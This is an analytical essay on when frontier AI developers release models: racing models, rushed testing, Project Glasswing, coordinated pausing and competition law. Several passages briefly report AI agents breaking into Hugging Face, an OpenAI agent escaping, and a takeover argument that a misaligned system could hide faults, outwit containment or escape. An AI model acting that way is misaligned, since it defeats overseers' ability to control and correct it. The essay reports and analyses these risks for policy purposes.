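Distrust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might never stop. When trust is low, both race until there is a disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop at once or never. Detecting a rival's decision to stop more quickly can make things worse at these levels, because each firm is tempted to continue until it sees the other stop, and then neither stops first. Similarly, a company that promises to delay a release only if its rivals also delay can end up not delaying, because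 no company goes first.

Their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is closer to pacing because firms can slow down and speed up again. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

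What happens depends on the hazard, which is roughly the rate at which racing leads to disaster:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If it is higher still, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses its lead for little benefit. But if each firm expects its rival to pace as long as it does too, and to race otherwise, both pace. This is "I wait while you wait" again, and it fails if firms can hide their progress for too long.

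The tolerable delay in revealing progress shrinks quickly as the danger falls. With a constant hazard and the discount rate in Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, their formula gives a maximum delay of 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Companies that see the danger as moderate would therefore need to reveal progress to each other much sooner than companies that see it as severe. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing progress before a model is deployed.

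These results may overstate how much restraint firms would show when the danger is misuse. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster would destroy both firms, which gives each a strong reason for restraint. If a customer used a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would be outsiders, and the developer might survive. The hazard to the company could then fall in the range where only racing is stable, even though the danger to the public was severe.

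### When knowing more makes things worse

A rival condition requires information about rivals, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to worry about that. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set by chance, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level.

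Teams also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind a rival winning. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. The two columns are not directly comparable because capability varies from 0 to 1.5 in the hostile case and from 0 to 0.5 in the milder one.

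| What teams know | Hostile teams (enmity 1) | Milder rivalry (enmity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 25% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 50% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team cuts its safety just enough to stay ahead of the second. At full enmity, a lead of 0.9 lets it choose a safety level of 0.9, but a lead of 0.2 allows only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. A company that learned its nearest competitor was two weeks behind might likewise drop its remaining tests.

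This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that openness helps, but the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once and can't react to each other's choices. Learning how close a rival is can tempt a company to cut corners, while learning that the rival has broken a commitment lets the company respond. A rule for sharing information could be designed to reveal test procedures and delays but not scores, though it would be hard to separate them completely.

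The earlier result also depends on the model's assumptions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states competing over a dangerous military technology. It finds that when states know each other's capabilities, they feel less pressure to cut safety if they are far apart, but cut it drastically if they are close. Overall, the race is less risky when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless a small lead is very likely to decide the winner.

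### What two identical firms leave out

The example of two firms and eight weeks leaves out at least three things that matter in practice: additional competitors, unequal leads and disagreement about risk.

More competitors generally worsen the rush to release. Qi finds that each additional firm makes release dates earlier, and concludes that breaking up a concentrated AI industry could make it less safe. Armstrong and colleagues also find that more teams usually increase the danger.

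Conditional promises also become less reliable as the number of rivals grows, because a promise to wait only while everyone else waits fails as soon as one firm defects. If each rival keeps its word with an independent probability of 90 percent, a firm can expect the agreement to hold 90 percent of the time with one rival, 66 percent with four, and 39 percent with nine.

Competition has less predictable effects when one side is ahead. In Qi's analysis, the faster firm releases first, and the slower one can take its time because it has already lost the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a partly similar conclusion about states. If the state that is behind is not very capable, or the two sides are only moderately hostile, it does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up.

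But a firm that is behind can also disrupt an agreement. Qi suggests that it may publish its model weights for free, giving up revenue to weaken the leader's hold on the market, and that the leader may rush to earn what it can before this happens. An agreement between the two leading companies would do little to stop that.

The example's most serious omission may be disagreement about risk, since its payoffs assume that both firms value eight weeks of testing equally. A firm that sincerely thinks its model is harmless sees the delay as a pure loss, so it may release early even if its rival would respond the same day. The rival can't tell it apart from Fudenberg and Koh's firm that never stops. Promises can't resolve the disagreement, but shared evidence about what the models can do might.

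### What testers and companies report

In the first well-known account of rushed testing, *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's final safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary from Investing.com, says the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter and that testing had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," and says OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI.

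Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked OpenAI about the story, and a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. This barely answered the question, because the framework sets no minimum testing time.

Press reports may overstate how much OpenAI cut its testing time. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a fall from months to days, and City AM compares the recent tests with the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4. But those six months also included safety research and repeated changes to the model. OpenAI has since automated most of its tests, which could account for some of the reduction. METR had longer access to GPT-5 that summer, which suggests that testing time did not simply keep shrinking.

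Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in late March 2025 and published the first safety document for the model about three weeks later, so customers were using it before outsiders could read about its risks. Google said that the launch was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand, and the late report doesn't mean that the tests were short.

Competitive pressure was still strong that winter. OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released major models between 12 and 24 November 2025. In December, Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources from other products to speed up the company's response. Qi also cites industry sources who said managers had overruled employees' requests for delays.

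Qi overstates the evidence by treating the November cluster as striking confirmation of the theory. Companies that buy similar chips and follow similar research might finish their models at about the same time even if none was watching the others.

The clearest comparable case from 2026 is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released without Apollo Research's assessment, though no public evidence shows that Anthropic chose the date because of a competitor's plans. Competition clearly pressures companies to release models sooner, but OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 show that a company can resist that pressure for at least a few weeks when a test result is alarming enough. It is unclear from these accounts whether the shorter tests missed a danger that longer ones would have caught.

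### The GPT-4 forecasts

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to study "acceleration risk", the danger that releasing GPT-4 would speed up competition at the expense of safety. The forecasters predicted how changing the model's release timing, publicity and sales method would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

The forecasters expected that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would reduce acceleration, and that announcing it more quietly than GPT-3 would also help. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of this risk, and released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the additional delay.

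Nobody can check these predictions now, but they suggest an effect that the simpler examples leave out. In the two-firm example, an early release changes only how the firms divide the market. A real launch can also lead competitors to invest more and work faster, so a company that delays might slow others down even if they have promised nothing in return. Amodei gave the same reason for holding back the first Claude in 2022.

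## Does delaying public release make people safer?

Delaying a release protects people from what customers might do with a model. It protects them much less from dangers that begin inside the company, where staff may already be using the model to build its successor. People who disagree about whether delay helps are often thinking of different dangers.

### What a delay can buy

The most direct benefit of delay is time to strengthen safeguards. In May 2026, about six weeks after giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. By October it had made progress. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports results from a test of multi-stage hacking operations. Without safeguards, the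 model succeeded in 34 of 50 trials. In the version open to everyone, the safeguards stopped it at the first prompt every time. These are Anthropic's own figures, and a determined attacker might get past safeguards that hold up in a test.

Delay also gives defenders a head start. If they find and patch a software flaw before attackers have a comparable model, attackers can't use the flaw against anyone who installs the patch. But the head start is short. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity only three months later.

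A quiet delay may reduce the pressure on rivals, as OpenAI's forecasters expected with GPT-4. Anthropic probably lost much of that benefit with Mythos, because it publicised the hacking ability of the model it was withholding.

The case for delay is strongest for open weights, because the developer can't recall them.

### The gap between staff and the public

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from late June 2026, argues against delay mainly because of the risk of a takeover, either by a misaligned AI system or by a small group of people who control one. If a company keeps a finished model from the public but uses it to automate AI research, that model helps build a more capable successor and influences the successor's goals. If the first model is misaligned or serves only a few people, the successor may have the same problem. By the time anyone debates the successor's release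 date, it is probably too late to correct this.

The company could in theory refuse to release the successor. On one view, this is unlikely to work, because a system capable of taking over could probably hide its faults, outwit the people trying to contain it, or escape. Someone might also steal it, and competition would push the company to sell something so useful.

Delaying release also leaves the public behind the company's own staff. Suppose, for illustration, that a company finishes a better model every four months, uses each one internally at once, and releases it five months after finishing it. The public would get each model a month after staff had moved on to the next. Fewer people would be looking for faults in the best model, and governments and voters would be judging AI by an outdated version. The company would also have the most powerful tools to itself, including some that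 outside safety researchers could use.

This gap would not grow if companies also slowed development and internal use, so the author objects only to delaying public release without slowing the other two. The author would have companies release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for research, the reverse of the usual order.

Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February and had not released the full model to the public four months later. The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because the risk of a global catastrophe from models at that level is quite low. That sets a high bar for harm, since a wave of attacks on hospitals would fall well short of a global catastrophe. Anthropic waited partly to prevent attacks on essential services.

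The post's author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse over weeks or months, but considers the effect unclear over one to five years and probably harmful in the longer run. Delaying release could also be a step towards delaying internal use, but the author wants supporters who have that aim to acknowledge it, at least to themselves. The author also concedes that the biggest drawback of public release may be that it speeds up AI research at other companies.

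### Which date matters for which risk

| Risk | What a later release does | Date that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Prevents it during the delay, and afterwards if someone has fixed the safeguards or the vulnerable software | Release |
| Theft of the model | Prevents copying through the model's answers, but not theft of the weights | Training, when the weights first exist |
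| Misaligned behaviour inside the company | Almost nothing | Training and internal deployment |
| AI speeding up AI research | Slows rivals, but not the developer | Internal deployment |

How much a delay protects against misuse depends on what people can fix in the meantime. A patch can permanently close a software flaw, but nobody can make the population resistant to a new pathogen in a few weeks. A short delay therefore helps against biological weapons mainly if the company uses it to improve the model's safeguards. Those safeguards may be easier to design than safeguards against hacking. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders much, whereas refusing to discuss software flaws also hampers the people trying to fix them.

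A thief can take a model's weights as soon as they exist, even before public release. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) therefore calls for internal protections, such as tighter access controls and measures against dishonest insiders. A long delay could make a theft more damaging, because most defenders would never have used the stolen model. Companies can also have many security weaknesses to repair. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still strengthening its defences in November.

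Delaying public release would not have prevented the clearest cases of misaligned behaviour in 2026, the Hugging Face break-in in July and the escape of OpenAI's experimental agent in September, because they happened during testing and training. OpenAI's pauses addressed the danger because they also covered training and internal use. An earlier release might help indirectly if outside users found a fault that staff had missed, but it would also expose them to it.

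Rivals can use a public model for their own research or train on its answers, which speeds them up and reduces the developer's lead. Withholding the model prevents this, but the developer can still use it for its own research. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its public models for frontier AI research. If that works, the company could release a model without giving rivals the full benefit, but only a limit on internal use would slow Anthropic's own research.

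The post therefore expresses concern about laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before releasing a frontier model. If this requirement delays public release but not internal use, it widens the gap between the two.

### Early access for defenders

A limited release gives defenders the model early while keeping it from most potential attackers. Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations, which used Mythos to look for flaws in important software. It added about 150 more organisations in June.

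In April, the month Glasswing began, OpenAI objected to limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners. It argued that attackers were already using weaker models and that hospitals, school districts and water utilities needed protection too. It proposed tiers of access, with stricter vetting and monitoring for users of the more permissive models. Small organisations that couldn't run the models themselves would get help through security companies.

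By October, Anthropic had adopted something similar. Its broadest tier was open to regional hospitals, small security firms and individual researchers who had reported flaws before. In the hacking test, the safeguards for that tier still blocked 46 of 50 trials. The safeguards for the next tier, for organisations that carry out authorised attacks on their own or clients' systems, blocked none. The third tier had the fewest restrictions and was reserved for organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applicants for that tier with the US government.

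If a company releases a restricted model widely, some defenders will lack the abilities they need. Giving a permissive model to only a small group leaves out most defenders. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that even a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one, because it does little to make people generally aware of what AI can do. The paper also considers the opposite strategy, in which companies keep public models well behind the frontier so that defenders always have better tools. That might be the best way to reduce misuse for some years. But it would be expensive and require discipline, and a sudden jump in the abilities of public models could then catch society unprepared.

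### What defenders did with the time

Defenders found far more flaws than they are known to have fixed. The best results came from organisations that maintain their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But Todd points out that fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

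The record is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the company's counts of reports and patches for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the counts for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
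| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period, while Anthropic sent them more than six new reports for every patch. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog.

That calculation overstates the danger, because many of the reports are wrong or unimportant. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received 34 reports, of which they rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Garrity's *The Anthropic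 Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also argues that repairs have stalled. The number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger rose only from 202 to 217 between September and November. However, Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic has a broader count of every reported flaw that maintainers have released a fix for, whether or not they replied to the report. That count rose from 421 to 629 over the same period, so repairs were slow but had not stalled.

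Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. Defenders may have patched the flaws in time, which would support delay, or most of the flaws may never have been very dangerous. The comparison with other flaws doesn't show which explanation is right. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* describes that rate as roughly normal.

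The main limit on open-source repairs seems to have been people's time, not access to Mythos. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. That month, Anthropic reported that business customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already generally available. That was more than 20 times the number of known open-source patches from Anthropic's scanning at the time. Anthropic says this is largely because businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

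The head start therefore mostly helped organisations with staff to make the repairs. Volunteer projects might benefit less from another month of delay than from money for more maintainers. Giving many people access to a weaker model may also lead to more repairs than giving a few people access to a stronger one.

### What would settle the dispute

Supporters of delay can reasonably answer the argument about internal use by saying that companies should restrict that use too, rather than release models sooner. Releasing Mythos in March would not have slowed Anthropic's research, and it would have given attackers a chance to find the same flaws before most defenders had started looking. OpenAI showed in August that a company can hold back training, internal work and a release at the same time.

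Critics can answer that companies will usually delay only the public release and keep using the model internally, because their own engineers rely on it. If so, a general policy of delay would mostly widen the gap between internal and public access. Critics can also say that early access protects most people only after maintainers release a fix and somebody installs it.

For hacking, repeated scans could help decide who is right. Just before a general release, the company would run the model on the software versions people have installed. It would compare products whose makers had early access with similar products whose makers did not. If the model found almost as many exploitable flaws in both groups, early access had achieved little. If the difference was large and still growing each month, there would be a good case for waiting longer. Anthropic warns that its count of patches does not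 guarantee that many people have installed them, so companies would have to measure installations too.

Testing the argument about the internal gap requires different evidence. Companies would need to publish when each model entered internal use, an estimate of how much it sped up their research, and the serious faults that outsiders found soon after launch. If outsiders often found dangerous faults that staff had missed, the case for earlier release would be stronger, at least for models that a developer can still switch off. If they rarely did, and the model had barely sped up research, delay would do little harm on either count. There is no comparable measure of how much power a company gains by keeping its best model to itself.

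## What rules have been proposed for the industry and for governments?

Proposals for the whole industry try to make rival developers wait too, by agreement or by law, so that a developer that delays a release doesn't lose customers to them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a useful test for such proposals from an essay Anthropic published in June 2026: a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

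### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed the most developed agreement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
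3. Other developers learn of the failure and apply the same restrictions to their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous ability and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work once they reach certain safety thresholds.

In the earlier example, a model failed a biological weapons test on 1 March. Under this scheme, the rival preparing a comparable model for 1 May would have to stop as well. If both developers met the thresholds on 1 July, both could release then. Each release date would depend on a competitor's test results, which companies don't normally see, rather than on the competitor's launches.

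That creates awkward incentives. A developer that is far behind loses little by failing a test, and its failure could hold up the leaders if their models count as similar. A leader has reason to avoid any test it might fail. Outside testers would reduce this avoidance, but a developer that is far behind would still have little to lose by failing. *Response to Coordinated pausing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the case for the scheme as solid but argues that feasibility problems remain, including developers' fear of falling behind.

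Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Felstead assesses the risk that each would break American competition law.

| Version | What binds developers | What triggers a pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Each developer's own decision | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | A failed test by a third party | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Notice from the auditor | Somewhat lower |
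| Pausing requirement | Law or regulation | Whatever the law specifies | None |

Of the proposals that don't need a law, a pause by all developers is the safest but the least likely to work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

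### Why an agreement to wait may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and a promise by two rivals not to release their models before July looks like such an agreement.

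Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company that relied on such leniency could face years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from states and private plaintiffs whatever the federal government decided.

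As the two-firm example showed, a conditional promise works only if rivals can quickly notice a breach and respond to it. Commitments, notification, verification and penalties make this possible, but they also make an agreement easier to challenge because they are evidence that the companies have one.

A company may still delay its own model, and courts have declined to treat firms as conspirators merely because they watch and follow one another. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 and Anthropic's in November were therefore legally safe. The promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with another project and start assisting it might not be. Felstead points out that this would presumably need the other project's consent, and so could become an agreement to restrict output.

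Anthropic wrote in June that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This announcement alone is not an agreement, but a court might find one if rivals replied and then acted on the exchange.

### Ways round competition law

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, used that term because he suspects the companies of wanting protection from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that his predecessor, Lina Khan, also saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was probably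 sufficient but offered to meet with any company that had a concern.

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked a panel of competition experts whether companies should get special protection if they agree that safety requires a slower rollout. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that official guidance would help. One respondent warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that shut out competitors.

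Companies currently have little guidance on collaborating with competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines in 2024 without replacing them, and opened a consultation on new ones in February (Amato, 2026, *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments*). The Justice Department was reportedly considering an update on AI safety by September. A company can also ask the department for a business review letter, which indicates in advance whether the department would challenge a specific plan.

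Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement on sharing cyberattack information as a possible model. Similar guidance for AI would cover companies that warn each other about a new jailbreak or a dangerous behaviour found in testing. It would not settle whether they may discuss release dates, which are much closer to the decisions that competitors are supposed to make independently. Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it, so a private plaintiff could still sue, although judges may find the guidance persuasive.

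AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a shared safety standard, such as a capability threshold, influences whether and when a competitor's model can launch. A common outside auditor with objective tests would reduce this danger, because no company could decide that a rival had failed.

A legal requirement to delay releases avoids the competition law problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Companies that want a joint delay therefore have a reason to ask for regulation. Their critics then cite the request as evidence that the companies want to control the market.

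### Laws that already apply

Existing laws mostly make developers explain a release. They seldom postpone one.

The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest. A company that signs it promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the day of release, or an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office therefore has no fixed period to review the results before launch. Under the AI Act itself, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

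The Code also reduces the work for "similarly safe or safer models". A company may skip independent outside evaluation for a particular risk if its new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The Code does not exclude using another developer's model as the reference, but the company must know enough about that model's design, abilities and safeguards, which will usually rule out a competitor's closed model. An open-weight model is a more realistic candidate.

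Unlike OpenAI's adjustment clause, this rule requires the reference model's own risks to be acceptable, so a reckless competitor does not make it easier for other developers to release their models. The rule can still lead to an earlier release, because skipping an outside evaluation saves time.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the main requirement as publishing a safety framework and system cards. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer must publish its report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. But a developer whose framework allowed it could describe a serious danger in the report and release the model the same day.

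In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later removed the prohibition and brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

### A government power to block releases

Anthropic supported such disclosure laws but argued in June 2026 that they were no longer enough. Its proposed framework would let the US government block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three risks worse. Developers would have to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to review their tests. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

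The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. A rival's behaviour would make no difference, so the government would not have to ask whether a competitor had already released something equally dangerous.

Anthropic circulated a narrower draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

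The word "imminent" is a problem for a rule about release dates. Before a launch, customers can't yet misuse the model, so the government might struggle to prove that an attack was about to happen. Once a model's weights are public, a court order would be too late. The June standard of "significant risk" is easier to apply before a release, but it gives officials more discretion.

Independent researchers had asked for a similar power a year earlier. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that government, academics and civil society should help set and oversee the thresholds, because the whole public bears the risk. Anthropic's June plan would give the government a veto, but developers would still write their own safety frameworks.

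Florida is seeking a similar result in court. Its attorney general has requested an order that would stop OpenAI from training new models without outside verification. Florida would not have to prove that a particular model was dangerous, because the lack of verification would be enough to block training. However, the order would bind only OpenAI. Other developers could continue training while OpenAI waited, unless they faced similar orders.

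### "Pacing the frontier"

By the summer, the debate had moved from releases to the speed of development. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible but did not ask for one to begin.

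Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

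The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. This is the only step Anthropic firmly promised to take, and it said it would do so regardless of what other companies did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Only this step would make a developer's pace depend on its rivals, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it would need government support because of competition law. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

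Altman agreed with the general aim. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied on 13 September that the two men should go ahead. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints his argument that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly at the frontier and need nobody's permission to slow down. In his view, making restraint conditional on an antitrust waiver and an approval system was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its regulator.

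Events partly support Sacks. OpenAI had already paused some training on its own, and Anthropic later postponed its next model. But both delays were short, and the idea of a duopoly is doubtful. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped for a year that autumn, Google would have been well placed to take the lead.

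Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of approval before release. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to wait, but that reason is much weaker for the worst risks, because a company could not pay for the damage from a mass-casualty attack and might not survive to be sued.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the capture argument in more detail. Audits cost large and small companies about the same, so they burden small ones more. The article predicts that a federal approval process based on model size would favour Anthropic over startups. However, Anthropic's June plan would exempt most startups because they fall below its revenue and spending limits. The concern is more persuasive for Meta, which is large enough for the rules to apply and whose open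 models compete with Anthropic's. A regulator that relied on experts close to the leading companies could also favour those companies, even if the rules did not.

Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes Sacks as calling compulsory testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for licences. He fears that approvals would take years, as they can for drugs and aircraft. A deadline for the regulator would limit the delay, but if models launched automatically when it passed, an understaffed agency would in practice approve everything.

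### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: technical controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not create a common auditor or specify a single way of testing. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law.

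The accord doesn't tie a release to any test result. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the board committee would be responsible for getting them fixed, but the company could release the model in the meantime. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

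Amodei signed and welcomed the accord. InfoCom reports that by November he was arguing that voluntary promises were not enough, because the public would be at risk if even one company withdrew.

### The five principles of November

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation. It would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) describes its five principles:

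1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a model's risks before release, and also when they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use under a clear procedure.
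3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent assessors would have access close to that of employees.
4. **A speed limit.** A developer would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching standards of safety and security.

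The power to block a model under the second and fifth principles could delay a public release, but the 60-to-90-day wait would not. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study each new model before it influences the development of another.

Suppose a developer finishes training a much stronger model on 1 February and plans to release it on 15 March. If the waiting period starts when training ends, the developer could still release the model on schedule, but could not use it to improve the next one until 2 April at the earliest, or 2 May under the longer wait. Customers would have the model before the company's researchers could use it for that purpose, which is close to the order *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends.

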